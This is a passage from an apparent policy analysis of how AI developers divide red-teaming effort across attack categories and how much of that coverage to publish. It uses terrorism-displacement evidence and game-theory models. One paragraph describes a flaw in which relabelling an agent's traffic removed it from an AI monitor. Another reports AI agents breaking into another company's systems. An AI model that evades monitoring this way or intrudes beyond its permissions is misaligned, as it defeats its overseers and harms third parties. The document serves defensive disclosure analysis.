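Planners can't use these models to predict how many attackers will move. Some of the best-known evidence comes from terrorism, where researchers could compare attacks before and after airports introduced metal detectors in the early 1970s.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to model how the numbers of different types of attack rose and fell together. They then estimated how six policies had changed those numbers. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased.

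A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, summarised in the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database, pooled five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security reduced hijackings by about 6.25 per unit of time and increased other attacks by about 6.8. Each change was statistically significant, but the overall effect on the two kinds of attack combined was not.

Taken at face value, this means other attacks rose slightly more than hijackings fell. However, four of the five studies used data from within the same two decades, so they are far from independent. They also lack a comparison group, and terrorism was changing for many other reasons at the time.

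Attack counts also don't measure how much harm each attack does. The kidnappings and assassinations in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* could be worse or less bad than the hijackings they may have replaced. NSF, the US government's science-funding agency, reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists began to attack people instead of buildings, the number of recorded incidents may have fallen but the harm to people rose. A planner should compare how harmful attacks are in the categories that attackers leave and enter. If 100 attackers stop seeking abusive text after a developer improves its defenses there, and ten of them try cyberattacks instead, the developer may still be worse off.

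The evidence on embassies is less clear. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley found 28 results on fortifying embassies or protecting diplomats. Three showed a fall in terrorism, six a rise and 19 no clear change. The researchers suggest that airports are easier to control than the streets outside an embassy or the routes diplomats travel. According to a summary from Public Safety Canada, their review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

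A rise in other attacks doesn't prove that hijackers switched, because different groups could have carried them out. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, therefore studied only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They used the Global Terrorism Database to see how these groups changed their methods, targets and weapons. Some kinds of attack increased, and others fell along with the hijackings. Hsu and Apel also note that earlier research on crime prevention had found displacement to be far from inevitable.

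### When crime does not move

Criminologists use "displacement" for crime that moves to another target and "diffusion of benefits" for the opposite effect, in which crime also falls where nobody added protection. Guerette and Bowers reviewed both effects in 2009. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they found 102 evaluations of crime-prevention measures that examined these effects, with 574 observations, and two people reviewed each observation independently.

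Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent. An observation counted if it was consistent with any displacement, however small, so 26 percent is not the share of crime that moved. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected place. The Center advises treating the percentages as a general guide.

In one example of diffusion, burglaries fell across the whole Kirkholt housing estate in England after only some of the houses got extra protection. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that potential offenders may hear about new measures without knowing exactly how far they extend, so they may avoid places that have no extra protection.

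A detailed coverage report could remove this advantage. If attackers know only that a developer has improved its safeguards, some may give up on every category. But if they can see that testers spent 34 days on cyberattacks and six on abusive text, they have less reason to avoid abusive text. The crime figures may therefore underestimate how much displacement would follow a detailed report.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI

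None of these studies concerns AI systems, and none isolates the effect of publishing where a defender has tested. Passengers can see a metal detector and know what it does, but attackers who read a coverage report learn only where testers worked. Many days of testing in a category may mean either that it is now well protected or that it was full of problems.

Switching may also be much easier for someone attacking an AI system. A hijacker who turns to kidnapping needs new plans, people and weapons, but a chatbot user can ask for something else in the next message. But a person who wants help with a particular crime may find the other categories useless, whereas a burglar can usually sell whatever they steal.

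Evidence from AI misuse has its own limits:

- **Developers' threat reports** describe misuse that the developer detected. If attackers move to a category with poor detection, the reports will show a decline.
- **Jailbreaks collected over time** can show that methods changed after a repair, but usually not whether the people who wrote them had read anything about the developer's testing.
- **Public attack competitions** set the targets and prizes, so the entrants' choices partly reflect the rules.

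Hu and colleagues retrained their attacker after each repair. Experiments like this show that new attacks are possible, but they can't measure how many real people would look for those attacks.

Researchers would need to separate the effect of publishing a report from the effect of the repairs it describes. They could take a period when the system stayed the same, measure how attacks on it changed after publication, and compare that with the change in attacks on a similar system whose developer published nothing.

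### Attackers who try harder

An attacker can respond to better defences by working harder in the same category. Majumdar and Chavan's model of a race between attacker and defender allows for this. In their main numerical example, the attacker gives up once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches 4. Both rates start at 1, and the attacker wins the race half the time. If the defender doubles both rates, the product reaches 4 and the attack stops.

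Before that point, attacks can become more intense as the system gets safer. If each unit of effort brings one discovery per unit of time on average, the attacker's most profitable effort is

√(threshold × discovery rate / repair rate) − discovery rate

The table uses this formula with a threshold of 4 and a repair rate of 1.

| Defender's discovery rate | Attacker's effort | Chance the attacker wins |
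|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

When the defender is slow, the attacker can usually win with little effort. As the defender speeds up, the attacker first searches harder to keep up, then cuts back when the extra effort is no longer worthwhile. Effort peaks when the attacker wins half the time, so more attempts after a developer improves its testing don't necessarily mean the testing failed. Faster repair, by contrast, always reduces the attacker's effort, because each win benefits the attacker for less time.

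The threshold rises when attacks become cheaper, which could happen if attackers get better automated tools. When Majumdar and Chavan cut the cost of attacker effort by a factor of eight, the threshold rose to 32. Their defender could buy faster discovery or faster repair, with repair costing twice as much per unit. Stopping every attack would have been too expensive, so the best plan still left the discovery rate at 1 and shortened successful attacks by raising the repair rate to 2.4. This reduced the expected time under attack to 0.30, compared with 0.79 for a defender who could buy only discovery.

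The same formulas can help explain when an attacker would change category. Suppose two categories both start with a threshold of 4 and rates of 1, and the attacker has time for only one. In each, the attacker expects to gain 2 and spend 1, for a profit of 1. If the defender doubles the discovery rate in the first category only, the attacker's profit there falls to about 0.34. An attacker who responds to the change will move to the second category and still win half the time, so the investment in the first protects the developer only against attackers who stay there.

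### Estimating the response from logs

To estimate how many attackers respond to a repair, a developer can list the accounts that regularly attacked the category beforehand and record what each one does over the following weeks. Hsu and Apel similarly followed groups that had already attacked aviation. Counting accounts is better than counting attempts, because a frustrated attacker may send many more messages after a repair without changing their aim.

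Suppose 100 accounts regularly sought help with cyberattacks. After a repair, 60 keep trying, 15 switch to another category and 25 disappear. If the planner treats each account as one attacker, 15 percent have switched, which is above the 11 percent break-even point. But with only 100 accounts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 23 percent.

Some accounts would have switched without the repair. If 5 percent of accounts in an unrepaired category also switched during the same weeks, the repair probably caused only about 10 of the 15 switches. But the count could also be too low, because the owners of the 25 missing accounts may have opened new accounts and moved to another category, though they may also have given up. The planner therefore can't tell from the logs whether the true figure is above or below 11 percent. The equalised allocation is the safer choice because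 it loses much less if the planner guesses wrong.

The planner can also use logs to estimate λ in the quantal response model. For categories A and C,

λ = change in ln(attacks on A / attacks on C) / change in (exposure of A − exposure of C)

Suppose A gets 200 attacks a week and C gets 500. A repair lowers A's exposure from 40 to 20, and attacks on A fall to 100 while C's exposure and attacks stay the same. The ratio of A's attacks to C's has halved, so λ is ln(0.5) / (−20), or about 0.035. That is almost exactly the value at which the equalised allocation becomes better than the best division for fixed attackers. The estimate doesn't distinguish attackers who quit from those who switch, so the planner should also check where the missing 100 attacks went.

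Both methods measure the response to a repair, which attackers notice when their attempts fail. The response to a published report could be smaller, because few attackers read it, or larger, because readers can switch categories without failing first.

### Asking experts to rank targets

When logs are thin, the planner can fall back on Wang and Bier's method of inferring attackers' motives from experts' rankings of possible targets.

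The running example shows the idea. Suppose attackers value both damage and notoriety, and success brings the same notoriety in every category. If w is the weight on damage, the attacker values success at

w × (stake / 100) + (1 − w)

Under the best division for fixed attackers, the chance of success is 0.23 in A and 0.37 in C. When value is multiplied by chance of success, the attacker prefers A only if w is above 0.5. An expert who ranks A first therefore implies that damage makes up more than half of what attackers value, even if they would never have offered that number. Ranking more categories, or the same categories under different divisions, would narrow the range for w further.

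Wang and Bier applied a more general version to ten US urban areas. Experts named the five most attractive cities and the least attractive one, and Wang and Bier used a statistical method to find the distribution of weights that best fitted each ranking. The model also included an unobserved attribute for anything that mattered to attackers but was missing from the list of attributes. A large weight on this attribute is a sign that the list is incomplete.

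When property loss and population were the only observed attributes, the unobserved attribute carried 40 percent of the weight for one expert. That expert had ranked Houston fourth and Philadelphia last, although Philadelphia had the larger population and expected loss. When Wang and Bier added air departures and bridge traffic, the weight on the unobserved attribute fell to 18 percent, and the recommended budget fitted the expert's ranking much better. For another expert, the same change reduced that weight only from 31 to 24 percent, so another attribute was probably still missing.

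Both experts were hypothetical, so the exercise demonstrates the method but doesn't test whether real experts predict attackers well. For an AI system, the attributes might include money, notoriety, ease of use and the risk of losing an account. After the next repair, the planner can compare the resulting predictions with the logs and give less weight to experts whose rankings were wrong.

### Attackers who leave for another system

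Some accounts that disappear after a repair may belong to attackers who now use another developer's model. These attackers no longer affect how the original developer should divide its budget, but it should count them as displaced when it estimates the repair's public benefit.

A developer can't tell from its own logs which attackers moved elsewhere and which gave up. Developers could learn more by comparing how often the same attack methods appear on their systems before and after one of them fixes a weakness. If attempts fall at one company and rise at another within a few weeks, attackers have plausibly moved between them, though a newly published jailbreak could produce the same pattern. The comparison will also miss attackers who download a model and run it on their own computers, where no developer keeps a log.

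## Deciding what to publish about coverage

A coverage report can contain the list of attack categories, the effort spent on each, the findings, the repairs, and the rule the planner used to assign the effort. Some of these help attackers much more than others, so a developer should decide separately whether to publish each one.

### What readers learn from each item

| Item | What attackers learn | What other readers learn |
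|---|---|---|
| Category list | Which kinds of attack nobody tested | Users can check for the risks they face, and other developers can check their own lists |
| Effort per category | Where testing was thin | Auditors can compare the effort with the stakes |
| Findings | How often attacks work, and sometimes how | Users can judge the remaining risk |
| Repairs | Which attacks to try on similar systems instead | Other developers can close the same weaknesses |
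| Rule | Which categories the planner was willing to leave weaker | Auditors can check whether the effort followed the rule |

The danger of publishing a flaw depends mostly on whether engineers have fixed it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found that it watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring. Publishing such a flaw before it is fixed gives readers a working method of attack, while publishing it afterwards mostly helps other developers who sort their traffic in a similar way.

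Publishing the allocation rule can reveal as much as publishing the day counts. Suppose a developer announces only that it minimised the expected loss given last year's attack shares. If repairs are equally fast everywhere, this rule makes attack share × exposure the same in every funded category, so exposure is inversely proportional to attack share. In the running example, the attack shares are 0.2 for help with cyberattacks (A), 0.3 for prompt injection through documents (B) and 0.5 for abusive text (C), so the exposures are in the ratio 5 : 3.3 : 2. An attacker who knows that few people seek help with cyberattacks can tell that A is the best choice without seeing the day counts. Announcing that the developer equalised exposure would not give attackers this clue.

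### Why a defender might want to be seen

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson found that the defender in their model prefers a public allocation to a secret one. One explanation is that attackers still form an expectation of a secret allocation, and in equilibrium that expectation is correct. A defender who publishes the same allocation therefore loses nothing, and may do better by publishing a different one that steers attackers towards less harmful targets. The earlier plan cut the loss to 6.3 by making abusive text very slightly easier than the other categories, which works only if attackers can see the difference.

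Computer-security researchers also favour openness, but for different reasons. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make attacks harder, because attackers first have to work out how it operates. But they object to relying on secrecy, because somebody can still find a hidden flaw, and people who could have helped to fix it, or avoided copying it, never hear about it.

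This is a strong argument for publishing the category list. If every test was in English, a Zulu speaker who reads the list may notice the gap immediately. But outside readers help only if they look closely and the developer acts on what they find. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who makes the same point about software whose code anyone can read.

Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, want developers to publish their threat models, which record what could go wrong with a product and what its designers did about it. Customers could then see which threats the product handles and which they must handle themselves. For example, a hospital comparing infusion pumps could learn that one sends its logs only to the manufacturer while another lets the hospital store them. Kohnfelder and Shostack also advise developers to include threats they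 have fully addressed, because readers otherwise can't tell whether anyone considered them.

They expect critics to call such a document a roadmap for attackers. They answer that if publication would help attackers, there is probably a real vulnerability, which the developer should fix instead of concealing. They add that determined attackers make their own roadmaps. Iran presumably kept the workings of its Natanz nuclear facility secret, but secrecy did not stop the Stuxnet malware. Their position paper supports the case with examples and does not test whether products became safer after publication.

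Their answer, "fix it first", also works less well for effort per category. Engineers can often change the design that a threat model describes, but a limited budget will always leave some categories with less effort, and day counts show which ones. If a weakness has no known fix, fixing it first may mean never publishing.

Accountability is a separate reason to publish. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) argues that a government can do more good than harm by revealing a target's known weaknesses, even if terrorists could use the information, when the target would otherwise stay poorly defended. For example, US Government Accountability Office reports on weak defences at commercial nuclear power plants played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Similarly, a developer that has to disclose that it spent two days testing for prompt injection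 may find the money for more. But if it would have done the extra testing anyway, publishing the weakness adds risk without improving protection.

### When silence protects

*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender that can disclose its allocation truthfully, give false information or say nothing. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends this to repeated attacks. The defender is one of two types, which may differ in how valuable the target is or how well its defences work, and only the defender knows which type it is. In each period, it spends on either short-lived protection, such as police patrols, or something more lasting, then sends a true signal, a false one or none. The attacker revises their beliefs after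 the signal and again after the result of any attack.

In some of the numerical examples, the defender does strictly better by hiding or lying, even when telling the truth costs least, because it can pass for a type of defender that is less attractive to attack. But if the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defender did in the last one, secrecy or deception helps for only one period.

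Both sides can be right because they make different assumptions about what attackers already know. Bier assumes that attackers know how much the defender values each target and don't try to infer this from the allocation. Zhuang and colleagues assume that the defender knows something attackers don't. They report that in earlier models without such private information, truthful disclosure was better than secrecy, or at least no worse.

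The running example shows how private information affects the decision to publish. Suppose the planner uses the equalised allocation, and everyone expects an exposure of 14.7 in each category. Testers then discover a weakness in B that nobody can repair, which raises its true exposure to 30. If the developer says nothing and attackers choose evenly among the three categories, the average loss is 19.8. If the developer publishes the finding, all attackers choose B and the loss is 30.

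However, attackers can learn the secret by trying. They expect attacks on B to succeed about 18 percent of the time, but the true rate is 37.5 percent. After about 23 attempts, on average, the results will favour the true rate by ten to one. Silence therefore gives the developer time to limit what the assistant can do with a document, but is unlikely to protect users for long. (A false coverage report might fool attackers too, but it would also mislead the customers and regulators who rely on it.)

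*On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* (Nikoofal and Zhuang, 2015) compares disclosing defences with keeping them secret, for a government that is unsure how terrorists value its targets. Disclosure gives the government a considerable advantage only if both sides value the targets similarly. If their values differ greatly, the government may spend too much on the targets it considers most valuable, or leave those it values less undefended and suffer more damage there. Under secrecy, the equilibrium plan defends every target, so a mistake about the attacker's values matters less.

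For red-teaming, this is mainly a reason not to publish a plan that depends on a guess about attackers' motives, such as the one with a loss of 6.3. The equalised allocation doesn't depend on such a guess, so it already has much of the robustness that Nikoofal and Zhuang find secrecy provides.

Few studies have measured what secrecy is worth. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks that slightly alter an image so that a classifier misidentifies it. The attackers had no access to the target model, so they prepared each image on a substitute. The tests covered 181 models, about half of them trained to resist such attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, attacks on a defended model lowered its accuracy by 8.1 percentage points if the substitute was also defended, but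 by only 2.5 points if it wasn't. So it helps attackers to know whether the target is defended.

But when Fenaux and colleagues analysed this as a game, the knowledge was worth only 0.46 points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for ImageNet, a larger collection. If attackers could also choose the best of the nine attacks, it was worth nothing for CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points for ImageNet. This is probably because defending a CIFAR-10 model is better on average whichever substitute attackers use, so attackers can guess that a sensible developer has done it, and hiding it achieves little. Withholding a coverage report may also achieve little if the stakes make the sensible division of the budget obvious to attackers.

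### The cost of publication in the running example

If the planner used the equalised allocation, publishing it costs nothing in the basic example, because no category has a higher exposure than another.

If the planner used the best division for fixed attackers, publication can raise the expected loss from 13.7 to 22.9. The full increase of 9.2 occurs only if nobody would have responded without the report and everyone responds to it. Otherwise, the cost is

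9.2 × increase in the share of attacks by responding attackers

Suppose 10 percent of attacks would come from people who had found the weakest category by trial and error, and publishing the day counts would raise the share from people who know the weakest category to 30 percent. Publication would then add about 1.8 to the expected loss per attack, which the developer can weigh against what it hopes to gain from outside criticism.

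The developer can also remove the added risk of publishing by doing more testing first. About nine and a half more tester-days, nearly all of them on A, would bring the exposures of A and B down to 14.7. The developer could then publish the day counts with no more risk than under the equalised allocation, and the loss to fixed attackers would fall to 11.9. If the budget is already spent, the number of extra days needed is a useful measure of how unsafe the division is to publish.

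These calculations assume that the estimates are right. If the developer has underestimated the stake or the vulnerability in one category, attackers with better estimates may recognise from the day counts that it got too little testing. But an outside expert may also notice the mistake and report it.

### Deterrence depends on belief

Publishing the allocation can also help the developer by persuading some attackers to give up. The equalised allocation should deter an attacker who has an alternative worth 15 points of exposure, but only if they know about it. An attacker who doesn't, and who assumes that the developer gave each category 20 days, will expect to gain 29.4 points from A. They will attack, and the developer will lose 14.7 points on average.

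They also need to believe the report. Let b be the probability they give to its being true, and suppose they would otherwise assume an equal division. They expect to gain

14.7b + 29.4(1 − b)

from attacking A, which falls below 15 only if b is above 98 percent. Few people would trust a developer's unsupported word that much. If the alternative were worth 20 instead, 64 percent would be enough. Publication therefore deters best when exposures are well below the value of the attacker's alternatives, or when somebody independent has checked the figures.

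The developer can also increase what attackers lose by attacking, for example by closing accounts after abuse. Bier's version of this loss includes the resources an attack uses, any retaliation, and the forgone value of attacking another defender. As the loss rises from a low level, spending on defence becomes more worthwhile because it can persuade attackers to give up. Once the loss is high, attacks are so unlikely that the defender should spend less.

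### Telling part of the truth

A defender can also release information selectively. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang et al., 2015) illustrates this with a wildlife sanctuary that has two lowland pastures and two mountain pastures. Each day, two rhinos graze in either the lowland pair or the mountain pair, one rhino per pasture. A ranger knows which pair they are in and can guard one pasture. A poacher knows only how often the rhinos choose each pair. The poacher gains 2 by reaching an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if caught at a guarded one, and loses 0.5 by going to an empty pasture. The ranger loses 10 if the poacher succeeds.

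Suppose the rhinos choose the lowlands 55 percent of the time, and the ranger guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. If the ranger says nothing, the poacher expects to gain 0.05 from the lowlands and goes there, and the ranger loses 2.75 on average.

Now suppose the ranger announces "lowlands" on 10 percent of all days, always truthfully, and says nothing on the rest. On the silent days, the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher expects to gain nothing and may as well stay home. On the other days, the poacher goes to the lowlands and the ranger loses 5 on average. Across all days, the loss falls to 0.5. Giving away the rhinos' location on some days makes the ranger's silence on the rest a stronger deterrent.

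This works because the two sides value the outcomes differently. Rabinovich and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, giving attackers extra information never helps the defender, since they can ignore it. The equalised allocation was designed for a zero-sum game, so no choice of partial messages can improve on it there. In other games, the possible improvement has no upper limit. But the defender has to announce its disclosure policy in advance, and outsiders must be able to verify that it followed the policy. A developer that publishes one report per model has few opportunities to build a record of following its policy.

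### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the share of indirect prompt injections that the model withstood in an automated test. A reader can't infer the testing effort from this figure, because a high score may reflect a strong model, weak attacks or extensive repair work. Knowing how many tester-days or distinct attacks the figure was based on would help an auditor distinguish between these explanations.

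Outside evaluators have begun to publish more about what they examined. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the resulting report describes the scope, methods, evidence and limits on access. But the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement. A broader METR report on several developers left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

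Legal duties also leave developers considerable freedom over what to publish. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on a model's systemic risks. The code, as published in 2025, asks them to publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. They can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also requires qualified independent evaluators to take part in model evaluations.

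California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year.

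Neither the EU code nor SB 53 calls for developers to publish tester-days by category, and both cover only the most serious risks. A developer could therefore comply fully without reporting how much effort it spent testing for abusive text. A planner who thinks users need that information will have to argue for publishing it voluntarily.

### Between silence and a full report

Charnock and colleagues discuss intermediate forms of disclosure for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. The developer can keep the review secret, let the evaluators state only that it took place, or let them publish a summary or a detailed report. The paper focuses on how developers use AI internally, but the same options would suit an audit of a red-teaming budget.

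Stating only that a review took place protects sensitive details, but readers may wrongly assume the testing was adequate. A summary gives them the conclusions, the main uncertainties and what access the evaluators had. Only a detailed report lets them examine the evidence, but it takes longer to prepare and exposes more sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the developer could redact sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would control the text and tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions.

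They also discuss an exit clause, under which the developer could block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade a reluctant developer to take part. But a developer would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad, so readers should treat a blocked report as a warning.

Another option is to share coverage information confidentially with customers. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this better than nothing, but point out that buyers who are still comparing products may not have access, and that nobody gets the benefit of wide public criticism.

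### Choosing a form of disclosure

**Full disclosure** is usually best for the category list, because outsiders can correct omissions and a serious attacker can probably guess most of it. If an outsider could spot an untested category with severe consequences, the developer should test it before publishing. Full disclosure of effort and the allocation rule is also reasonable when the highest exposures are nearly equal, or when some attackers have good alternatives and an auditor can vouch for the figures.

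**Delayed disclosure** suits findings about weaknesses that engineers can fix. Security researchers already use a version of it, which Hall and colleagues call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay long enough for a fix. If several systems share the weakness, the developer should either count the delay from the slowest affected company's repair or set a firm deadline so that one company can't postpone publication forever. Delay can also make day counts safer to publish, because they then describe an old version of the system, but it won't help much if the planner neglects the same category in the next version.

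**Aggregated disclosure** is useful when the division leaves one category noticeably weaker and the developer has no budget for more testing. Under the best division for fixed attackers, the developer could truthfully state that it spent 60 days on three categories and at least 15 on each. This would show readers that no category was ignored while telling attackers little about which was weakest. The developer should not publish the rule with this statement, since attackers could use it to identify A. Aggregation also preserves some of the uncertainty that may discourage attackers from trying categories with little protection. However, outsiders can't tell whether 15 days was enough for a category with a high stake.

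**Auditor-only disclosure** makes sense for weaknesses that nobody can repair soon, working attack prompts, and estimates that attackers couldn't easily obtain. The auditors need enough access to check the division, and someone to report to who can act if they find it inadequate. Charnock and colleagues suggest a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board, and eventually a government body for serious unresolved problems. They also warn that a court may be able to compel the release of documents once a developer shares them, so the agreement should cover this.

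Disclosing a weakness privately can reduce the pressure on a developer to fix it. Shapiro and Siegel describe a dilemma in US policy on critical infrastructure: firms share more about their vulnerabilities with the government if it protects them from liability, but that protection makes them less likely to fix what they reveal. An auditor should therefore set a deadline for each repair and publish whether the developer met it, even if the weakness stays secret.

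A developer can combine these forms. In the running example, a planner who used the equalised allocation could publish the categories, day counts and rule at release, describe repaired weaknesses after other developers have had time to respond, and show unrepaired ones only to auditors. If the planner used the division for fixed attackers, the developer should either pay for the extra nine and a half days before publishing the same details, or publish the 15-day minimum and give the exact figures and the rule to auditors.
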